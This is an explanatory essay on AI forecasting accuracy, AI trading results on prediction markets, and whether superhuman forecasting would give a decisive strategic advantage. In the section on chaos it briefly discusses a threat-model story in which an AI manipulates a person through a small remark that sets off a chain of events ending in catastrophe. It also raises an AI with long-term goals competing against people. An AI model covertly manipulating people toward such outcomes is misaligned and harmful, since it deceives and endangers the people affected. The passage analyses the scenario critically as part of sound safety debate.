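Contracts on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, often settle within days or weeks. Bettors therefore learn whether their forecasts are accurate much sooner than a reinsurer, which could wait centuries to find out whether its hurricane model is right. An AI system whose forecasts are more accurate than the market prices can prove it quickly and has a chance to profit.

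### How accurate are AI forecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before. But the Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

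Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. A team's score is 100 times its lead in log score. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. By Kelly's identity, someone who used the professionals' probabilities to bet at the bots' odds would have grown her wealth at a rate of about 20% per question in the second quarter of 2025 and about 0.3% in summer 2026.

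Bots took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the ranking. In the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, describes recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results".

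Matching the best humans doesn't guarantee a profit, because a bettor has to know something that the price leaves out.

### How a less accurate forecast can have an edge

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten AI agents search the news and forecast separately, another agent investigates their disagreements, and a final step moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. The researchers tested the system on 322 heavily traded contracts about politics, economics and technology, at five dates each. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But a combination that gave about one third of the weight to the AI's forecast and two thirds to the market price scored 0.106.

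The mixture does better because the two forecasts make partly different errors. If the AI gets weight w, the mixture's Brier score is

(1 − w) × market's score + w × AI's score − w(1 − w)D,

where D is the average squared disagreement between the AI and the price. The best weight is one third only if D is about 0.045, which means that they typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points. On average, the AI was right about the direction but went three times too far, so its real edge was about seven points.

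A Kelly bettor who combined the two forecasts, as Benter did, would have grown her wealth by about 1% per bet at prices near 50 cents, before costs. If she had used the AI's forecasts alone, she would have lost money.

The size of this edge is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight runs from 12% to 47%, and the five forecasts for each contract share one outcome. The events had also already happened, and although the researchers tried to keep later news out of the AI's searches, they estimate that about 1.65% of the results revealed some. They also ran the system on live markets, where leaks are impossible. It scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 contracts had closed, too few to show which was more accurate.

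### Do better scores bring better returns?

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, propose a staking rule for forecasters who may be wrong about their own accuracy. For a yes/no contract with price q and forecast p, the bettor buys 2(p − q) contracts, or bets against the event if this number is negative. Her profit before costs is then exactly

her accuracy gain over the price + (p − q)².

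She can therefore make money even if her score is worse than the market's, provided she disagrees with the market enough. Suppose the price is 50%, she says 90% and the correct probability is 60%. Her expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.08, but she still makes ten cents on average on each contract she buys. By the same formula, Bridgewater's system would have earned about three cents per question, or at least seven cents per contract, before costs. Unlike the Kelly bettor, someone who follows this rule can keep every stake small compared with her wealth, so overconfidence is less likely to ruin her.

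Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 language models about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The table splits the simulated returns of five leading entries into the formula's two parts. B and C are different prompts.

| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% |
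| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6% | +22.9% | +7.3% |

Most of the 18 models lost money. The three that were more accurate than the market earned the most, though GPT-5.5 made money without being more accurate than the market. The staking rule mattered at least as much as the choice of model. With full Kelly stakes, four of the five entries in the table lost everything, and the fifth had a huge gain with an even larger margin of error.

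The simulation used quoted buying and selling prices but assumed that the bettor's own orders never moved them. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee as 0.07 × p(1 − p) dollars per contract, rounded up, where p is the price, and puts the average at 1.2 to 1.3 cents. Before rounding, the fee is at most 7% of the money staked, enough to cancel most of the return in the last row but not the larger returns above it. Traders who post an offer and wait pay only a quarter as much, according to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), but they risk adverse selection.

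Gu and colleagues also tried their rule with real money on Kalshi. Over 26 days in April and May 2026, an agent running Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67, after $26.31 in fees. The 80% return depended heavily on a few trades, and it falls to 24% without the three best and three worst. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm, and the exchange earns fees when people trade.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with real money in *Prediction Arena*, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same family as the agent in the profitable pilot, lost 30.5%.

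Differences between the two tests could explain this. Gu and colleagues excluded the kinds of market that language models forecast badly and used a formula to set the stakes. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same list of markets, including weather, cryptocurrencies and stock indices, and let each model choose its own stakes, up to 15% of the account per market. Those models traded every 15 to 45 minutes, and buying and selling prices were often two to five cents apart. Luck can also make a $200 account grow by 80% in a month.

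On Polymarket, where the same six models could search for markets themselves, they lost an average of only 1.1% in four weeks. They also traded much less there, and one didn't trade at all. A version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets but still lost 1.85% of its money, which can happen when a bettor pays too much for contracts.

### The publicised profits

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a Kalshi portfolio that started at $100,000, according to the September 2026 Hindustan Times article. At that rate, it would grow about 26% a year. But three months is a short record. If a portfolio like this typically swings by 20% a year, one with no edge would gain 6% or more in about 27% of three-month periods. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the company also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%, but says this could be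 luck.

Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, "used AI tools" to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The Hindustan Times puts the final sum at $1.94 million and ranks the return sixth in the exchange's history.

Multiplying $35 by about 55,000 doesn't require extraordinary accuracy. It requires log growth of about 10.9. At 2% growth per bet, the 60/40 forecaster, whose accuracy gain is only 0.01, would typically need about 545 independent bets, or two to three a day for seven months. If she paid 52 cents instead of 50 for each contract, she would need about 850.

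It requires people willing to take the other side of large bets. With $1 million, a Kelly bettor with this edge would stake well over $100,000 at a time, but Astral Codex Ten says people can put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced contract before its price corrects. Suppose the 60/40 forecaster buys contracts at 52 cents and can stake at most $5,000 on each. She then makes an average of about $770 per bet, so earning $1.9 million takes roughly 2,500 bets, or about 12 a day. A person would struggle to research that many contracts, but an AI system could scan hundreds of markets a week. If that is how Summer made his money, he profited more from making many bets than from unusual accuracy.

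He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the feat, because the easy money on Kalshi is limited, his AI had already taken it, and rivals with similar systems had arrived. Evidence from elections also suggests that edges are easier to find where few people trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested election models based on polls, not AI. None would have profited against Kalshi's prices in the presidential contests, where people traded more than $200 million. The one clear gain, before fees, came from House district contracts that were six days old and hardly traded.

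### Could the winners have been lucky?

Someone with no edge who trades at fair prices can't grow her wealth on average, so whatever strategy she uses, her chance of multiplying her money by 55,000 is at most one in 55,000. If a million people each tried this with $35, up to about 18 of them would end up with $1.94 million. Far fewer people probably bet like that, and fees lower their chances, but the pool of traders is large. A Wall Street Journal analysis of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts, reported in Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*, found that 0.1% of accounts took 67% of the profits. Kalshi says it has 2.9 unprofitable users for every profitable one.

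The same article describes a former cook, John Pederson, who turned about $2,000 into $41,000 on Kalshi, partly with a sports strategy he developed with AI's help. He then bet all of it that a celebrity would say a particular word on television, and lost. If he had stopped before that bet, he might have been counted as another AI forecasting success.

Summer's success is more likely to reflect skill than an unknown winner's, because Preseen's bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, though it had fallen to about 40th partway through the summer one. But we can't tell from "used AI tools" how many of the decisions the AI made. People can also make large profits on Kalshi without an AI forecaster. Edwin Dorsey, a former investigative journalist, made nearly $2 million there in 2026, according to Mint's *Who is the mystery trader Kenobi?*. Almost half came from one event, the return of Nvidia's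 chief executive, which he had judged likely after studying photographs and television interviews.

The press reports about Summer don't include an audit or a list of his trades and deposits, so outsiders can't tell whether he made hundreds of moderately good bets or a few lucky ones, or whether he added money along the way.

### What would count as good evidence?

In a convincing test, researchers would name the accounts, models and staking rules before trading starts, then report every account, including those that fail. They would record the AI's probability and the available price before each order, along with fees and any unfilled orders. They could then use Gu and colleagues' formula to work out how much of the profit came from accuracy and how much from disagreeing with the market.

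The test would also need many independent events. At prices near 50%, a forecaster with a seven-point edge, like the one implied by the Bridgewater results, needs about 800 questions before her accuracy gain is two standard errors above zero. A bettor who makes 12 bets a day could reach 800 in about ten weeks, but bets on the same election or the same football match would add much less evidence. The accounts would also have to be large enough to move prices, because a profit on $200 is weak evidence of what $1 million would earn.

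Prediction Arena comes closest to this design because it used real money and reported all six accounts, but it tested models from early 2026 that chose their own stakes. The newer Metaculus results, published in December 2026, measure accuracy but involve no trading. The most informative next step would be to repeat Prediction Arena using Gu and colleagues' staking rule and the models that beat market prices in their simulation.

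## Would a superhuman forecaster near the ceiling hold a large strategic advantage?

AI systems that trade on prediction markets soon run out of mispriced contracts. A company, government or army could use better forecasts in other ways, such as deciding which products to develop or when to move supplies. If one of them had an AI system at the predictability ceiling and its rivals did not, its advantage could be very large or hardly noticeable.

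Sceptics argue that the advantage would be small. They say that forecasts of the distant future have a low accuracy ceiling, so AI will be only slightly more accurate than people with good tools, and that slightly better accuracy brings only slightly more power.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman say that a sophisticated model can beat a simple rule of thumb, such as the historical average, by a wide margin at short range. They expect that margin to shrink to nothing as forecasts reach further ahead. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Because strategy depends on events years away, they expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage. They accept that AI will surpass people at work such as software engineering, where someone can soon check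 the result.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim about the second step. They think much of the error in forecasting is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams with simple automated tools.

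### How low is the ceiling at long range?

The best support for the first step comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days predict worse than historical averages for the same place. No amount of intelligence can make up for missing measurements, and better measurements help only a little. If errors double every two days, measuring today's weather twice as accurately extends a useful forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately extends it by only about 20.

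This rules out some stories about superhuman AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in his next conversation, starting a long chain of events that only the AI foresaw and that ends in catastrophe. The AI's forecast would fail because some event in such a chain would depend on something chaotic.

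Chaotic systems can still have predictable statistics. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but climate records show how often it rains at that time of year. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might predict such statistics better than people do and find patterns that people have missed. But in some systems, the statistics also change unpredictably.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Nobody can plan beyond a few bounces in pinball, because the ball's path is chaotic. The best possible chess play is far above the human level. A superhuman mind would have a large advantage only at chess, so whether it would have a large strategic advantage depends on which of these games strategy resembles.

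*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that a simple version of the chaos argument would also prove that people can't plan. People can plan because they have found regularities in the world, so the argument works against AI only if people have already found nearly all of those regularities. Critics of Barak and Edelman's essay add that economic output and technology have kept growing for centuries instead of settling at an average, so some things must be predictable at long range. A defender of the essay could reply that a simple trend line captures most of that growth and the rest is mostly noise. This would be another example of the flat maximum, and the history of growth alone can't show whether a more refined forecast would do much better.

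Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for the heads of large companies and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

AI Impacts points out that leaders' average scores could be lower simply because leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma. If the heads of large companies are the top 0.1% on some overall measure of suitability, their average of 0.85 means that test scores correlate at about 0.25 with suitability, which is modest but not negligible. The data also cover only the human range and don't measure forecasting. AI Impacts concludes that Barak and Edelman have given a reason to expect a smaller gap in skill between AI and people, but haven't shown that the gap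 is close to zero.

### How much room is left above the best people?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress in AI, agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argues that someone looking for the limit would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Humans also weren't selected by evolution for their Brier scores, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the best possible one.

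This history shows that earlier guesses about the ceiling were too low, but it doesn't show how far away the ceiling is now, because each advance could be smaller than the last. The group concedes that the remaining room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much".

*AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events have falsified Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions or soon will. Their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform professional forecasters has held so far, but only narrowly. By autumn 2026, the best AI systems had roughly matched those forecasters.

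AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI forecasters will become only slightly superhuman. It argues that even a superintelligence could do little better than give the stronger of two top sports teams a 60% chance, and that most questions people care about are similar. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks sport is unusually hard to predict. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs, professionals' Brier scores are 0.13 better than those of someone who always says 50%. He puts the same margin at 0.04 for sports markets. But part of this difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so it doesn't show how much a superhuman forecaster could add on the hard ones.

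Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. In August 2026 he estimated the limit of forecasting skill in three ways, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He then considered events that a market puts at 50% and that go on to happen, and estimated the average probability the best possible AI would give them. The last two columns of the table assume the AI is calibrated.

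| Assumed lead of the best possible AI over the best people | Score | Average probability for events that happen | Brier gain over the market | Typical disagreement with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% | 0.02 | 14 points |
| As large as the lead of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% | 0.03 | 17 points |
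| Like the lead of the best possible chess player over top humans | 85 | 62% | 0.06 | 24 points |

These averages are close to 50%, but they hide much larger disagreements. The 60/40 forecaster's average is only 52%, and an average of 54% could come from a calibrated forecaster who says 64% on half of the questions and 36% on the rest.

Even the lowest estimate therefore implies twice the accuracy gain of the 60/40 forecaster. At even money and before costs, a Kelly bettor with this gain would increase her wealth by about 4% per bet and double it in about 17 bets. Someone with a 50% decision threshold would avoid 7% of the possible loss on each decision. At the highest estimate, the bettor's wealth would grow by about 13% per bet.

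Astral Codex Ten warns that these estimates rest on rough arithmetic that relied increasingly on AI. They are also sensitive to Samotsvety's score, which the essay gives as 50 by the team's own records but perhaps only 40 in messier conditions. The team's lead over professionals is therefore between 5 and 15 points. Applying that range consistently gives a limit of 45 to 65 by the second method. For the third, the essay compares a three-pawn handicap in chess with three times Samotsvety's lead, which gives a limit of 55 to 95. All three estimates are for questions that a market puts at 50%, where there is the most room to disagree.

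### Does a slight advantage stay slight?

Critics of Barak and Edelman's essay attack the third step most directly. They argue that a general who can forecast the weather one day further ahead than his enemy might win a campaign, because he only needs to forecast better than his enemy does. They also suggest that someone who can make large bets on future events could turn slightly better predictions into a decisive advantage.

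The size of a superhuman forecaster's strategic advantage depends on the number of contests. Suppose two rivals meet in a series of independent, equally important rounds, and whoever wins more rounds wins overall. If the better forecaster has a 54% chance of winning each round, she wins about 61% of 11-round series, 79% of 101-round series and 99% of 1,001-round series.

| Chance of winning each round | Wins over 11 rounds | Over 101 rounds | Over 1,001 rounds |
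|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 55% | 66% | 90% |
| 54% | 61% | 79% | 99% |
| 64% | 83% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

The 54% in this table means something different from Alexander's 54%. A forecaster who says 64% or 36% when the market says 50% picks the right side 64% of the time, so the bottom row would apply to her if rounds depended only on forecasting. Most contests also depend on money, skill and strength, so her forecasts may raise her chance of winning by much less.

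Slight accuracy gains can therefore add up to a large advantage over a long enough series, but many important contests are short. A government that faced five such rounds a year would need about ten years to play 51. With a 54% chance of winning each round, it would have a 72% chance of winning most of them. If one round counted for more than all the others combined, as a decisive battle might, the government's chance of winning overall would be 54% however many rounds it played.

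Correlation between rounds also limits the advantage. If every pair of rounds has a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because the same mistaken belief affects many forecasts, the chance of winning the 1,001-round series falls from 99% to about 78%. Adding more rounds cannot raise it above about 79%.

A forecaster with a small edge is still unlikely to complete a long plan that fails if any one step fails. With a 54% chance at each of ten steps, she completes the plan 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% at 50% per step. Even at 64%, she succeeds only about once in 87 attempts. This supports Barak and Edelman's doubts about elaborate strategies, which they call "three-dimensional chess". A better forecaster gains more from many simple, separate decisions, because she can lose hundreds of them and still come out ahead.

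Large bets don't remove the need for many rounds, because a bigger stake raises the amount the forecaster can win or lose but not her chance of winning. If she stakes everything on a single round with a 54% chance of winning, she has a 46% chance of losing everything.

### Adjusting the stakes and having the authority to act

A forecaster gains much more if she can decide how much to risk each time. Suppose she starts with $100 and wins 54% of 1,001 even-money bets. If she always stakes $1, her average profit is about $80. If she always stakes 8% of her current money (the Kelly stake), she typically ends up with about $2,500, as long as people will still take the larger bets.

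Being able to decline a round can be even more valuable. Suppose she knows the answer to one question in 25 for certain and knows no more than her rival about the rest, which gives her an accuracy gain of 0.01. If she has to play every round for the same stake, she wins 52% of them. If she can skip the other 24, she wins every round she plays. An investor can often skip rounds like this, but a government under attack can't wait for a question on which it has better information.

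Whoever has the forecast also needs money or authority to act on it. If an AI adviser's forecasts would raise a manager's chance of winning each round from 50% to 54%, but he follows them half the time, his chance rises only to 52%. He then wins 90% of 1,001-round series instead of 99%.

A manager might have good reason to hesitate before relying on a superhuman forecaster. Barak and Edelman doubt that a company's board would trust an AI whose strategy nobody could explain or evaluate until years later. A forecasting record can partly replace an explanation, but someone with a 54% chance of success per round needs about 620 rounds before her record is two standard errors above 50%. An AI could build such a record quickly on questions that close within weeks, but on ten-year questions it couldn't do so before the manager had to decide.

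### When rivals have the same forecasts

If both sides use the same AI forecaster, its accuracy helps both but gives neither an advantage over the other, however far it exceeds human ability. Barak and Edelman therefore ask how an AI with long-term goals would compete against people who have AI tools, rather than against people without them.

Exclusive access may not last long. Another Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that general-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. At five rounds a year, six months is enough for two or three rounds, and someone with a 54% chance of winning each round has a 56% chance of winning at least two out of three. If there were 12 independent rounds a day, she would play about 2,200 in six months and would be almost certain to win most of them.

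A company that keeps improving its system could stay six months ahead of the public models, but its lead would be only six months of progress. On ForecastBench, the models' Brier scores improved by roughly 0.016 a year, or about 0.008 in six months. If the newer forecasts are calibrated and use all the information in the older ones, the two typically differ by about nine percentage points. That difference is nearly as large as the 60/40 forecaster's disagreement with the consensus, and it is valuable to anyone who can use it often. But as the best systems approach the ceiling, six months of progress will add less, and rivals will catch up even without access to the newest model.

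A company could also reserve its best forecaster for its own use. One of Alexander's reviewers at Astral Codex Ten suspects that AI companies already take strategic advice from unreleased models, though Alexander says the reviewer has minimal inside information.

Even a forecaster that nobody else has may give its owner no information that rivals lack. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older language model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Anyone could get almost the same forecasts by looking up the prices. Good Judgment also reports a Financial Times test on decisions about US interest rates, in which an AI system was no more accurate than the market. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in doubting AI. The test is also little evidence about questions that nobody trades, because many well-informed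 people already bet on interest rates.

### Questions that nobody forecasts now

Most decisions have no market price or professional forecast to improve on. According to Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. An AI system can answer a question about one company's supplier or one town's budget in minutes.

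For such questions, the baseline is whatever the decision-maker would have guessed. On Metaculus, professionals' Brier scores were 0.13 better than a constant forecast of 50%. That is more than six times the 0.02 gain in Alexander's lowest estimate for the best possible AI. If users' thresholds are spread evenly, a gain of 0.13 saves them an average of 6.5% of the possible loss. On a decision with $20,000 at risk, that is $1,300, which is less than the $5,000 cost of a human team but far more than the cost of asking an AI. A firm that makes 1,000 such decisions a year would save $1.3 million.

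Real managers usually know more about their own business than a forecaster who says 50% to everything, and most of their questions may be harder than those on Metaculus, so these figures are probably too high. But they suggest that a company could gain more from ordinary forecasts on a thousand neglected questions than from superhuman forecasts on the few that already have a market. Alexander similarly suspects that governments would gain much less from better forecasts than from listening to the existing ones.

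Because the AI systems that provide these forecasts are widely available, a firm's rivals can save the same money. The firm gets ahead of them only if it asks better questions or acts faster on the answers. A forecaster also needs thousands of separate small decisions to turn a slight advantage into a reliable one.

### Forecasting what a choice would change

An ordinary forecast gives the probability of an event, but a manager choosing between two actions needs to know how likely the event would be after each. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The staff thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether they were better than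 an average intelligent person. The Institute is preparing a better test.

Choosing between two actions also means comparing two forecasts, each with its own error. If each forecast is typically off by ten points and the errors are independent, the estimated difference is typically off by about 14. When the actions' effects differ by only a few points, the AI could easily recommend the worse one.

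Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the manager's question. Suppose the economy is bad half the time and will stay as it is whoever wins the next election. The opposition wins 80% of the time when the economy is bad and 40% when it is good. A correct forecaster would then put the chance of a bad economy next year at 67% if the opposition wins and 25% if it loses. The election result has no effect on the economy in this example, but someone might conclude from these forecasts that electing the opposition harms it.

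A forecaster can separate cause from coincidence by comparing cases that are alike in everything else that matters. With ten yes/no factors to hold constant, such as whether the economy was already bad or the country was at war, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to forecast. That is far too much work for people but easy for an AI. At least one company already does something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor, and more computing power doesn't help her notice which one is missing.

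Researchers can rarely check a causal forecast, because they never see what would have happened after the other choice. The Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this with Freeciv, a strategy game based on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and continue the game many times to measure the decision's effect. If AI systems forecast these effects well, that would be encouraging evidence, although the real world is much more complicated and an AI system can't replay it.

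According to the same Astral Codex Ten essay, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Some experts regard these misses as one large correlated error, which even a good forecaster will occasionally make. Correlated errors are particularly harmful to someone who relies on such forecasts to plan against rivals, because many of her decisions go wrong at once.

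Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test, although the sceptical argument depends on them. The Astral Codex Ten essay mentions only one encouraging study, which tested people's forecasts over 25 years, not an AI's. Ideally, researchers would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI, have it forecast those events, and compare its accuracy over different lengths of time. If a superhuman AI's lead over simple rules disappeared within a few years, Barak and Edelman would be right about the AI chief executive. If the lead lasted for decades, the AI's owner could also gain from better forecasts in decisions about factories, alliances and research, where rivals might discover their mistakes too late to correct them.
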